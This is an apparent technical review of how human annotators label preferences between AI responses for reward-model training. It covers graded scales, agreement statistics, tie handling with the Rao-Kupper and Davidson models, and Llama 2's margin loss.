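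The change could also have come from the annotators Meta recruited during collection, who may have needed a larger difference before labelling a response "significantly better". Having them label a few pairs from the first batches would help separate the two explanations. If they gave those pairs their original labels, the change came from the responses rather than the annotators' thresholds.

Touvron and colleagues also noticed that reward scores fell gradually over the batches, and took this as a sign that annotators were writing harder prompts, as Meta had asked. Harder prompts can make responses harder to judge, so some of the growth in "negligibly better / unsure" could come from annotators being less sure rather than from responses being more similar. Because Meta used one label for both, we can't tell which it was from the trend.

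This drift limits what can be concluded from counting labels. If one dataset has twice as many "significantly better" labels as another, its annotators may be more decisive, or its responses may have come from models that were less alike. The same label may also mean something different in the last week of annotation than it did in the first.

### Some people stretch the scale

Much of the evidence on how individuals use a scale comes from ratings of single items. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored AI responses from 0 to 100 for a dataset called PRISM. Some people squeezed their scores into a narrow range, some spread them widely, and some were generous or harsh across the board. Raj described each person with a straight line:

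rating = stretch × reward model score + baseline.

The typical error in predicting a person's ratings was 25.5 points with a single line fitted for everyone. Giving each person their own line, adjusted towards the average because most people had supplied few ratings, reduced the error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points. Personal habits therefore affect the ratings, but most of the error remains after accounting for them.

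Comparing responses should remove part of this problem. If the same person rates two responses, the difference between the ratings is

rating of A − rating of B = stretch × (score of A − score of B).

Comparing two responses cancels the annotator's baseline, so a generous annotator and a harsh one should give the same comparison. Raj's tests suggest that the baseline accounts for more of the improvement than the stretch does, which favours comparisons. But comparing doesn't remove the stretch, so an annotator who spreads out their ratings may also choose "much better" more readily, even when they see the same difference as everyone else.

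In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same concern about ratings of art. People use the range of scores differently, so an average rating reflects the raters' habits as well as the painting's quality. They asked 15 experts to rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5.

The same experts then compared paintings in pairs, and their rankings agreed more closely. Agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, on a measure from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). However, the experts only had to choose A, B or a tie. Asking "how much better?" would have given them a scale that each could again use differently. The advantage that Zhao and colleagues found for comparisons may therefore apply to the direction of a graded label and much less to its strength.

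Raj found that what developers already know about their annotators hardly helps to correct for these habits. Of the six characteristics he tested, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baselines. Developers instead need enough labels from each annotator to learn that person's habits, as OpenAI did when it set a separate confidence cut-off for each annotator. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by ranking signs of strength, such as response time, only within groups like one annotator's comparisons.

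### Some answers don't reflect a settled preference

All of this assumes that the annotator has a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have none. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind.

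Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for people who had unknowingly scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers think the greeting offered nothing to have a preference about. The answer about West did offer something, but a person could see it as balanced one day and evasive the next.

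They examined 44 cases like these and judged that 25 involved no real preference, while 14 involved one that the person had constructed at the time. These proportions don't measure how common the problem is, since the researchers selected cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. Answers can also vary far more on a 0-to-100 scale than across four labels. But a graded comparison can have the same problem. An annotator who sees two nearly identical greetings still has to say which is better and by how much, and the label doesn't show that the question had no real answer.

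Inconsistent annotators' scores were also biased. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people scored how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Averaging over more annotators wouldn't remove this bias, because the errors tend to go in the same direction.

Repeating a question can show whether an annotator changes their mind, but not whether annotators understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third. An annotator who looks for emotional support could call the same warm but vague response "much better" every time, and that consistent label would still mislead a developer who thought the question was about information.

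## Do finer scales produce less consistent labels?

Two annotators give exactly the same label less often on a finer scale, even if they judge the responses just as well as before. To test whether extra levels make people less consistent, we need a measure that doesn't fall merely because the scale has more options, such as how often annotators agree on which response is better. Survey research gives some reason to think that people use seven or eight levels at least as reliably as three or four, but its participants gave opinions on shops and politics, which may be easier than comparing two long responses.

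### The same judgements on three scales

Suppose that response A is better than response B by 1 unit, and that two annotators each perceive this difference with their own random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each annotator then prefers A 84% of the time, and the chance that both prefer the same response is

0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73.

Now give the same two people four answers, with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. Each of them chooses "A much better" 50% of the time, "A slightly better" 34%, "B slightly better" 14% and "B much better" 2%. The chance that they give the same answer is

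0.50² + 0.34² + 0.14² + 0.02² = 0.39.

With eight answers, and thresholds every 0.5 from −1.5 to 1.5, the chance drops to 20%.

| Answers on the scale | Same answer | Same direction | Same answer if both choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 73% | 25% |
| 8 | 20% | 73% | 12.5% |

The annotators perceive the responses equally well in every row, so we can't use exact agreement to judge which scale they use more consistently. The finer labels lose no information, because every threshold on the four-answer scale is also a threshold on the eight-answer scale. A developer can merge neighbouring answers to recover the four-answer labels and their 39% agreement.

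Weighted kappa, by contrast, rises as the scale gets finer. If the true differences between responses across a whole dataset vary around zero, also with a standard deviation of 1, quadratic kappa for these annotators is 0.33 with two answers, 0.44 with four and 0.47 with eight, and it approaches 0.50 with still finer scales. Most of the extra disagreements are only one step apart, and quadratic weights hardly penalise those. Going from four answers to eight raises kappa very little because the steps are already much smaller than the annotators' typical error.

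Real annotators also put their thresholds in different places. If one of the two annotators needs twice as large a difference before saying "much better" (thresholds at −2, 0 and 2), exact agreement on the four-answer scale falls from 39% to 33%, while agreement on direction stays at 73%.

Anthropic's row of buttons and Meta's two questions both have eight possible outcomes, so this calculation gives no reason to expect more exact matches on one than on the other. It assumes that the scale doesn't affect how well people read. A long row of buttons might tire annotators and make their perception noisier, which would reduce agreement on which response is better. Having to say how much better a response is might instead make them read more closely.

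### What Anthropic's 63% measures

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on which response was better 63% of the time, which is at least the right kind of number to compare across scales. Two equally reliable people would agree that often if each picked the better response about 75% of the time.

Bai and colleagues calculated the agreement rate from about 320 comparisons, so chance alone could move it by five percentage points either way. They suspect that the sample was harder than usual, because their reward models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But the test set contained no comparisons in which the crowdworker had clicked one of the two weakest buttons, and including those would probably have lowered agreement.

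Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' labels. A model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual mistakes, so low agreement between two people doesn't make their labels useless for training.

Anthropic didn't have a second group choose between the same responses with only A and B buttons, so we can't tell from the 63% whether the other six buttons made the crowdworkers' choices better or worse.

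### How filtering produces high kappas

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference data, which used six graded options, gave three values of quadratic kappa:

| Stage | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|
| Raw labels | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three closest labels and dropping comparisons where those spanned more than two points | 0.843 |
| After also dropping comparisons that averaged to zero | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues take the first jump as a sign that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. But keeping only the labels closest to each other will raise agreement whatever the labels mean.

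The filters guarantee that if three labels remain for a comparison, all three favour the same response. NVIDIA coded the labels from −3 to 3 with no zero, so three labels within two points of each other can favour different responses only if each is −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to 0, and the last filter removes the comparison.

The filters can produce a high kappa even when the labels are random. If three annotators each choose among the six options by rolling a die, one comparison in four passes both filters, and quadratic kappa for those that pass is 0.77. It is 0.86 if moving from −1 to 1 counts as two points, as it does in NVIDIA's filter.

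NVIDIA's annotators had a raw kappa of 0.489, whereas random labels would give about zero. Their kappa is close to the values in the invented dataset above, where the annotators' errors were as large as the real differences between pairs. The raw figure is a more useful measure of individual annotators' consistency than 0.878, which is the kappa for the cleaned dataset.

The first filter also depends on how many people labelled each comparison, which ranged from three to five. If five people give valid labels, at least three must prefer the same response, and their labels can't be more than two points apart, so the comparison always passes the filter, however much the annotators disagree.

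### Why kappas from different datasets are hard to compare

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same six options and the same first filter on a much larger dataset, with 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists for science, programming and languages other than English. Overall, quadratic kappa was 0.890. The researchers kept comparisons that averaged to zero in this analysis and left them out only when training reward models.

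The paper lists 0.878 for the older HelpSteer2-Preference data, next to a count of 9,125 comparisons. But 0.878 was the value for the 7,118 comparisons left after NVIDIA dropped the zeros. The value for all 9,125 is 0.843.

| Data | Comparisons | Quadratic kappa | Standard deviation of final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
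| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2, zeros included | 9,125 | 0.843 | 1.72 |

The researchers credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering for the high values. The spread of the labels probably matters too. Kappa compares actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and chance disagreement is larger when a dataset has many strong labels in both directions. The two datasets with the lowest kappas also have the least spread.

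Multiplying one minus kappa by the variance of the labels roughly removes this effect. The result is 0.43 for the general data and 0.41 for the multilingual data. By this measure, annotators disagreed by about the same amount in both datasets, and the multilingual data simply had fewer clear winners. The estimate is crude because the variance comes from averaged labels rather than individual ones.

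It isn't clear why the spread differs. Scale AI managed the annotators for the general, science and code data, where "better" was a common answer in both directions. Another company, Translated, managed the multilingual annotators, whose averaged labels clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses therefore more alike. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from before April 2023.

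Neither explanation is enough alone. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where labels clustered around zero, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. So the mix of labels changed a lot between groups of annotators using the same six options. If two developers with different scales report different kappas, the scale may explain little of the difference.

Because HelpSteer3 went through the same filter, the perfect agreement that Khorasani and colleagues found among its stronger labels was guaranteed in advance.

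### How many answers should a survey offer?

Psychologists have tested the effect of scale length more directly, by giving the same people the same questions with different numbers of answer options. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated five qualities, such as cleanliness and promptness of service, on every scale from 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. The scales came in a different random order for each person, and only the ends had labels, "very poor" and "very good". One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

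| Points on the scale | Correlation between first and second answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.90 |

People were more consistent with eight points than with four, by a statistically significant margin. This fits the threshold calculation, because a correlation, like quadratic kappa, penalizes near misses only lightly, so it rises at first as the scale gets finer. The calculation doesn't predict the decline with very fine scales. The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the eight-point and nine-point scales, which suggests that a scale can become too fine for people to use well. But the 101-point scale also differed in format, because people wrote down a number instead of circling one.

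The gains were modest, and they weren't significant on every measure. Preston and Colman also correlated the ratings with each person's overall opinion of the shop or restaurant. The correlation was 0.85 with four points and 0.87 with eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People liked the 10-point scale best, closely followed by the 7-point and 9-point scales.

Earlier studies disagree. Preston and Colman cite work by Matell and Jacoby in 1971, who tried scales with 2 to 19 points and concluded that reliability didn't depend on the number of points. They also cite a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, which is closer to the annotation problem because it measured agreement between raters. Agreement improved as scales grew to seven points, then barely changed, even with 100 points.

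The eight-point scale in these surveys has eight possible outcomes, as do Anthropic's and Meta's scales. The four-point result applies to a shorter scale, on which annotators could only rate one response "much better" or "slightly better" than the other.

### Do labels and two-step questions help?

Meta's format, unlike Anthropic's, describes every level with a phrase and asks about direction and strength in separate questions. Survey researchers have also studied both features.

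Krosnick and Berent (1990), in *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching*, compared questions with and without these features in four experiments on political opinions. In one style, people placed themselves on a seven-point scale with labels only at the ends. In the other, they first chose a side, for example Republican, Democrat or independent. Party supporters then said whether their support was strong or weak, and independents said whether they leaned towards a party. This also sorts people into seven groups, each with a verbal label.

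The researchers randomly assigned people to a style and asked the same questions again one to three months later. In the first three experiments, people using the two-step style repeated their answers more often:

| Participants | One step, only ends labelled | Two steps, all labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 63 residents of the Columbus, Ohio area, by telephone | 38.5% | 61.9% |
| National US sample of 494, by telephone | 44.3% | 56.6% |
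| 77 students, on paper | 45.9% | 63.3% |

These results don't show whether the labels or the two steps made the difference. A fourth experiment, with students in face-to-face interviews, added a one-step scale on which every point had a label. People repeated 58.9% of their answers when only the ends had labels and 57.8% when every point did. With labels and two steps, they repeated 68.0%. So the second step seems to have helped, while the labels alone did not. Krosnick and Berent don't rule out an effect of labels, since several earlier experiments had found one.

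They think two steps help because people no longer have to choose directly between some neighbouring points, such as weak Republican and independent who leans Republican. In the first experiment, people who had placed themselves one point from either end repeated that answer 62% of the time with two steps and 28% with one. The number of steps made no significant difference for people who had placed themselves at the ends.

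Another possibility is that people remember two-step answers better. In the paper experiment, 63.9% of the two-step group said they could remember their earlier answers, compared with 39.0% of the one-step group. But those who said they remembered weren't noticeably more consistent.

I would be cautious about the size of these effects.

The percentage of identical answers rises if a format merely concentrates people's answers on fewer of the seven points, as it does when a scale has fewer levels. The fourth experiment had only about 35 people per format, and its result is just significant if each person's five answers are treated as separate observations. The second step raised consistency by 16.5 percentage points for party identification but slightly lowered it for opinions on US involvement in Central America.

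Later work is mixed. *Satisfied With Your Satisfaction Scale* found that two-step (branched) questions performed about as well as a one-step scale, and advised against them because they take more effort. *Do branched rating scales have better test-retest reliability than unbranched scales* (2013) calls the evidence for the advantages of branched scales "quite meagre".

Developers who do ask in two steps can draw on *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs* (Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas, 2009), which tested how many levels of strength to offer. The researchers judged each format by how well people's answers predicted related opinions, such as how well approval of President Bush predicted support for military spending. Compared with asking only for direction, offering two levels of strength made that relationship 9.5% stronger, and offering three made it 18.1% stronger.

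Three levels on each side plus a neutral middle make a seven-point scale. Malhotra and colleagues also tried nine points by asking people in the middle which way they leaned. This didn't help in one survey and made the answers significantly less predictive in another. They didn't offer four levels of strength, so their results support NVIDIA's three levels over two but don't show whether Meta's fourth is worth having.

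### What carries over to comparing two responses

The survey results make it unlikely that eight outcomes are too many for people to handle, but they are weaker evidence that eight are better than four. Preston and Colman's participants were recalling a place they knew, and their answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.86 or more on every scale. NVIDIA's raw kappa of 0.489 measures agreement between different people, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but annotators' judgements of AI responses are probably much noisier. Extra levels add little when the noise is larger than the steps between levels.

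Annotators can also be consistent over time without agreeing with each other. Someone who always needs a huge difference before saying "much better" will repeat their own answers reliably but still disagree with other people. More levels give such habits more chances to affect the labels. Two-step questions wouldn't fix this, because each person would still have to decide in the second step what "much better" means.

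The case for asking direction first rests partly on questions people already have an answer to. Many Americans, for example, already think of themselves as strong or weak supporters of a party. Annotators don't start with a settled view of how much better one explanation of photosynthesis is than another, so their judgements may be more like the opinions on Central America, where the second step didn't help in the fourth experiment. Meta's format might still be more consistent than Anthropic's, but these surveys are weak evidence for that.

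### A trial that would answer the question

None of the annotation projects described so far had comparable groups label the same pairs of responses, one group using Anthropic's row of buttons and the other Meta's two questions. NVIDIA's work comes closest, because its annotators rated each response on a five-point scale and then compared the two. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a quadratic kappa of 0.465 for the initial helpfulness ratings, close to the 0.489 for the raw comparisons. However, this tests rating responses against comparing them, rather than a shorter comparison scale against a longer one.

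A proper trial would draw annotators from one pool, give them the same guidelines and pairs, and randomly assign each person to one of five formats:

| Format | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Choose A or B | Baseline for direction |
| One row of four labelled answers | Whether asking for strength changes the choice, compared with the baseline |
| One row of eight labelled answers | Whether more levels matter, compared with four |
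| One row of eight buttons without phrases, like Anthropic's | Whether labels matter, compared with eight labelled answers |
| A or B, then one of four labelled strengths, like Meta's | Whether two steps matter, compared with eight labelled answers |

The main result would be how often annotators agree on which response is better. If they agreed less often with eight labelled answers than with four, the extra levels would be reducing consistency. If they agreed equally often, the researchers could merge the eight answers into four and check whether the merged labels agree as often as those from people who only had four. A separate panel could then vote on each pair to show whether finer strength labels predict the vote better. The researchers should also time the annotators, because a format that takes 20% longer produces about 17% fewer labels in the same time.

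The researchers would need to analyse all the labels before filtering, and to ask some annotators the same questions again a few weeks later with the two responses in the opposite order. They would also need many annotators in each group, because otherwise a few people with unusual thresholds could cause a difference that looks like an effect of the format.

Detecting a change in agreement from 65% to 68% would take about 4,000 pairs per format, with two people labelling each pair. All five formats would need about 40,000 labels, less than a sixth of the number Meta's annotators delivered in the last weekly batch for Llama 2.

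## Should annotators be allowed to call a tie?

A tie option is mainly worth offering if the developer plans to train on the ties. When two responses are nearly equal, a forced choice is probably little better than a coin flip. But most developers who can identify near-ties discard them, and a tie button adds little if they discard the ties it records too.

### What a forced answer is worth

Anthropic's row of buttons and Meta's two questions both have an even number of outcomes, so neither has a midpoint. NVIDIA copied this design for HelpSteer2-Preference because, as Wang and colleagues explain, it discourages annotators from staying neutral and makes them look harder for differences. An annotator with an "equal" button can press it instead of reading two long explanations closely, and so miss an error in one of them.

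The objection to forbidding ties is that sometimes neither response is better. In one pair from Anthropic's data, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The dataset records the first as better. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, cite this example from earlier work in which ten reward models scored the pair, with an average gap of 0.0027 between the two responses.

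We can roughly quantify this dispute with the threshold model of how annotators choose a label. Suppose A is better by 0.5, and an annotator would call a tie whenever the perceived difference is under 0.5 in either direction. That happens 23% of the time. If the annotator has to choose in those cases and goes with whichever response seems better, they pick A 53% of the time. An annotator who would call a tie for any difference under 1.6 does so 64% of the time, and picks A in 58% of those cases when forced to choose. So forcing a choice recovers more information when annotators would otherwise call ties freely, which is the behaviour NVIDIA was worried about.

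Llama 2's results are in the same range. Its helpfulness reward model predicted only 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" choices. But the calculation leaves out NVIDIA's main hope, that people perceive differences more accurately when they can't opt out. All of NVIDIA's annotators had the same options, so we can't tell from its data whether that happened.

### The pairs that averaged to zero

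After NVIDIA removed the pairs with the widest disagreements, 22% of the remaining pairs averaged to zero. Given how the filter works, annotators on each of these pairs were split between "response 1 is slightly better" and "response 2 is slightly better", usually by two votes to one.

If two responses are equal and three annotators guess which is slightly better, they split three times in four. Otherwise they agree by chance, and the pair stays in the dataset as a slight preference. So if all the pairs that averaged to zero were guesses, chance agreement would account for about another 7% of pairs, or over a fifth of the slight preferences. The share would be higher for pairs with four or five annotators, because NVIDIA kept only the three closest labels.

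The filter also removes real preferences, because three votes are too few to reliably distinguish a weak preference from a tie. If 60% of people prefer A, three annotators still split 72% of the time, compared with 75% for a true tie.

This also weakens the best evidence for forced choice, which is that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs they had rated as equally helpful. Guessing would produce a consistent preference in 25% of pairs with three annotators and 62.5% with four. Without knowing how many pairs had three, four or five annotators, we can't tell how much of the 45.5% reflects real preferences.

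### Slight preferences favour the second response

Guesses do less harm if they favour each response equally often. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators chose the second response in 56% of slight preferences (18.5% of all pairs, against 14.8% for the first response) but in only 52% of stronger ones.

Annotators chose the second response more often either because they favour what they read last or because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. The second response also got the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for the first. That fits a difference in model strength, but reading order could have affected the ratings too. Showing half the annotators each pair in reverse order would have distinguished the two explanations.

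The overall lead of 5.1 percentage points is small compared with the position bias of 25% to 75% that Wang and colleagues cite for AI judges. But averaging annotators' labels doesn't remove a bias they share. If each of three people picks the second of two equal responses 55% of the time, all three pick it 17% of the time and all three pick the first only 9% of the time. A tie button would give them another option when they see no difference.

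### Four ways to handle a near-tie

| Treatment | Example | What the model learns from a near-tie | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | Anthropic's weakest labels | Nothing | Few examples of responses that deserve similar scores |
| Keep it with no margin | Llama 2 | An ordinary win for the annotator's choice | Guesses count as real preferences |
| Average several annotators | HelpSteer2-Preference | Nothing if they split, a preference if they agree | At least three times the labelling, and lucky agreements survive |
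| Offer a tie button | Arena | That the scores should be close, if the loss can use ties | People may press it to save effort or because they are unsure |

Developers commonly discard near-ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the Llama 3 developers ran DPO only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better". Qwen2's developers avoided near-ties by having a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses.

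Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models, lets them call a tie. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of about 160,000 comparisons from three Arena datasets were ties. Arena's Bradley-Terry ratings count a tie as a win plus a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings closer together.

Tang and colleagues tried skipping those updates. Across four rating systems, this made predictions of later results, including ties, 0.5–3% more accurate in relative terms. Skipping the same number of random updates made no difference. Ties were 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how likely a tie was.

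Ties on easy prompts are a problem when ranking models, because two models that both name the capital of France correctly may differ greatly in general ability. They are much less of a problem for a reward model, which scores individual responses. The two answers are equally good, so a tie is the right label.

### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, but statisticians have extended it to include one. *When Less Is More* lists versions from 1960, 1967 and 1970.

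Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold *c*. If *d* is A's score minus B's,

P(A wins) = σ(d − c)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − c)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. This is the threshold model with three answers and thresholds at −*c* and *c*. For *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, A wins with probability σ(0) = 50%, B wins with probability σ(−1) = 27%, and 23% of comparisons are ties. Bradley-Terry would give A 62% and B 38%.

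Davidson's 1970 model starts from a different requirement, that allowing ties shouldn't change the odds of A beating B. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + k·e^(−d/2))

P(B wins) = e^(−d) × P(A wins)

P(tie) = k·e^(−d/2) × P(A wins).

Here *k* controls how common ties are. Setting it to 0.65 makes equally good responses tie 24% of the time, the same rate as in Rao and Kupper's model with *c* = 0.5.

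| True gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% / 24% / 38% | 38% / 24% / 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% / 23% / 27% | 47% / 24% / 29% |
| 2 | 82% / 11% / 8% | 73% / 17% / 10% |
| 4 | 97% / 2% / 1% | 90% / 8% / 2% |

The models are hard to tell apart for close pairs, but they make different predictions about what happens when a developer ignores ties. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 and the developer fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to a large amount of data.

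| If ties follow | Gap learned after discarding ties | Gap learned if annotators guess on ties |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Davidson | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Discarding ties is harmless under Davidson's model and exaggerates the gap under Rao and Kupper's. Random guesses shrink the gap under both.

Liu, Ge and Zhu prove the shrinkage result for Rao and Kupper's model. The gap between two responses shrinks by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), where θ = e^*c*. This limit is only 0.12 when *c* = 0.5. When *c* = 1.6, it is 0.95, and a true gap of 3 becomes 2.15. The order of the responses doesn't change, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps.

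Their proof assumes that annotators choose at random when they would rather have called a tie. If annotators instead pick whichever response seems better, as in the 53% example above, their forced answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the gap doesn't shrink. Forced choice therefore distorts the gaps only to the extent that annotators are guessing.

### Does training on ties help?

The simplest way to train on a tie is to use a soft label of 0.5, which counts the pair as half a win for each response:

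loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

This loss is lowest when the scores are equal. It equals the average loss when annotators are forced to choose and do so at random, so a soft label has the same average effect on training as those random choices, but with less noise. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* and found that including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model when the number of training pairs was held fixed.

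Other researchers use the tie probabilities from Rao and Kupper or Davidson. Most have tested them with DPO, where the reward gap comes from how far training has raised the probability of one response relative to the other.

Chen and colleagues had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the translations worse. When they used either tie model instead, quality did not drop, and the trained model stayed closer to the starting model.

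Their test on new sentences also shows a drawback of discarding ties. After training on clear preferences alone, the model's gaps on tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2. It scored one of two near-identical translations much higher than the other, in no consistent direction. Training on ties with the Rao-Kupper model cut the standard deviation to 1.3. The share of ties identified rose from 33% to 72%, while the share of clear preferences identified fell from 87% to 75%.

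In the 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also report gains over DPO in mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's slides, a tie in the mathematical work was a pair of different solutions to a problem that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts.

Liu, Ge and Zhu's results are harder to interpret. When they corrected for the shrinkage in Anthropic's data, a small model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. But Anthropic had already removed the comparisons with the weakest labels, where most of the forced guesses should have been, so the correction may have helped for some other reason. Liu, Ge and Zhu also asked two AI models to find ties among the more than 160,000 pairs. One found 847 and the other found 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on which model judged the pairs.

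Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a test with human labels in *TODO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the Rao-Kupper model with *c* = 0.5 and measured how often the trained model predicted the preferred response.

| Training data | DPO | Rao-Kupper version |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (AI ratings), no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Arena (human labels), no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
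| Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Adding ties hurt DPO on both datasets. It helped the Rao-Kupper version on the human labels but not on the AI ratings, where a tie meant GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. The Rao-Kupper version also beat DPO on UltraFeedback when the data contained no ties, so some of its advantage must come from subtracting *c* from the gap on ordinary wins.

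These projects also differ on how common ties should be. Guo and colleagues' threshold implies that equally good responses tie 24% of the time, Chen and colleagues chose 50%, and Liu, Ge and Zhu's best setting implies 67%. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds from the labels instead of picking them by hand.

None of these methods distinguishes ties where the annotator thought the responses were equal from ties where the annotator couldn't judge them. If an annotator couldn't judge between two contradictory answers about a tax rule, training the model to score them equally would be a mistake, since one may be badly wrong. A developer who wants to train on ties should give annotators a separate "can't tell" button and leave the pairs marked that way out of training.

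## How did Llama 2 turn four ratings into margins, and what did it gain?

Meta gave each of its four strength labels a number, the margin, and trained the reward model to score the preferred response higher by more than that number. In Touvron and colleagues' tests, the margins made the helpfulness reward model about half a percentage point more accurate overall, with a larger gain on "significantly better" pairs. The margins also split the reward scores into two clusters, which they warned could affect reinforcement learning.

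### The loss and the two sets of margins

The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(reward gap − m),

where *m* depends on the annotator's label. Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to give more widely separated scores to responses that differed more. They set the margins by hand and tried two versions:

| Annotator's label | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
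| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

The small margins are the large ones divided by three, so the experiment tested the margins' size but not their relative spacing. Both sets space the levels equally, although the accuracy for each label suggests that the top level should be further from the rest. In describing the loss, Touvron and colleagues don't say which set the final reward models used.

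A margin has the same effect as adding points to the rejected response's score before comparing the two responses. For example, an annotator might label a pair "significantly better" when the reward model currently scores the preferred response 1 point higher.

| Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, a margin of 1 reduces that difference to 0, so the loss is what the ordinary formula gives for two equal scores. A margin of 3 reduces it to −2, so the loss is what the ordinary formula gives when the preferred response scores 2 points lower.

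The gradient weight is σ(m − reward gap), and it measures how hard training pushes the two scores apart. The large margin makes this pair push more than three times as hard as it would with no margin. Early in training, when the reward gap is near zero for most pairs, the weights look like this:

| Annotator's label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
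| Better | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The contrast grows as the model learns. Once the gap on a "significantly better" pair reaches 3, its weight is 0.05 with no margin but 0.50 with a margin of 3. The model therefore keeps learning from clear preferences long after they would have almost stopped affecting it under the ordinary loss. Pairs with the weakest label get the same weight as they would without margins, but they have less influence relative to the other pairs.

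Meta also trained its helpfulness model on open-source datasets, including Anthropic's. None of these used Meta's four labels, so the table gives no margin for their comparisons.

### Why the loss never asks for a small gap

A small margin doesn't train the reward model to give similar scores to two responses when one is only "slightly better", because the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows. With a margin of 1, the loss for such a pair is 0.47 at a gap of 1.5, 0.13 at a gap of 3 and 0.02 at a gap of 5. The loss is therefore almost zero when a reward model scores two near-identical recipes 5 points apart, provided it has them in the right order.

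Both sets of margins push "slightly better" pairs further apart than the ordinary loss does, and "significantly better" pairs further still. Any limit on the gap between scores has to come from elsewhere, such as other pairs that pull the same scores in the opposite direction. Meta also trained for only one pass through the data, because longer training could lead to overfitting.

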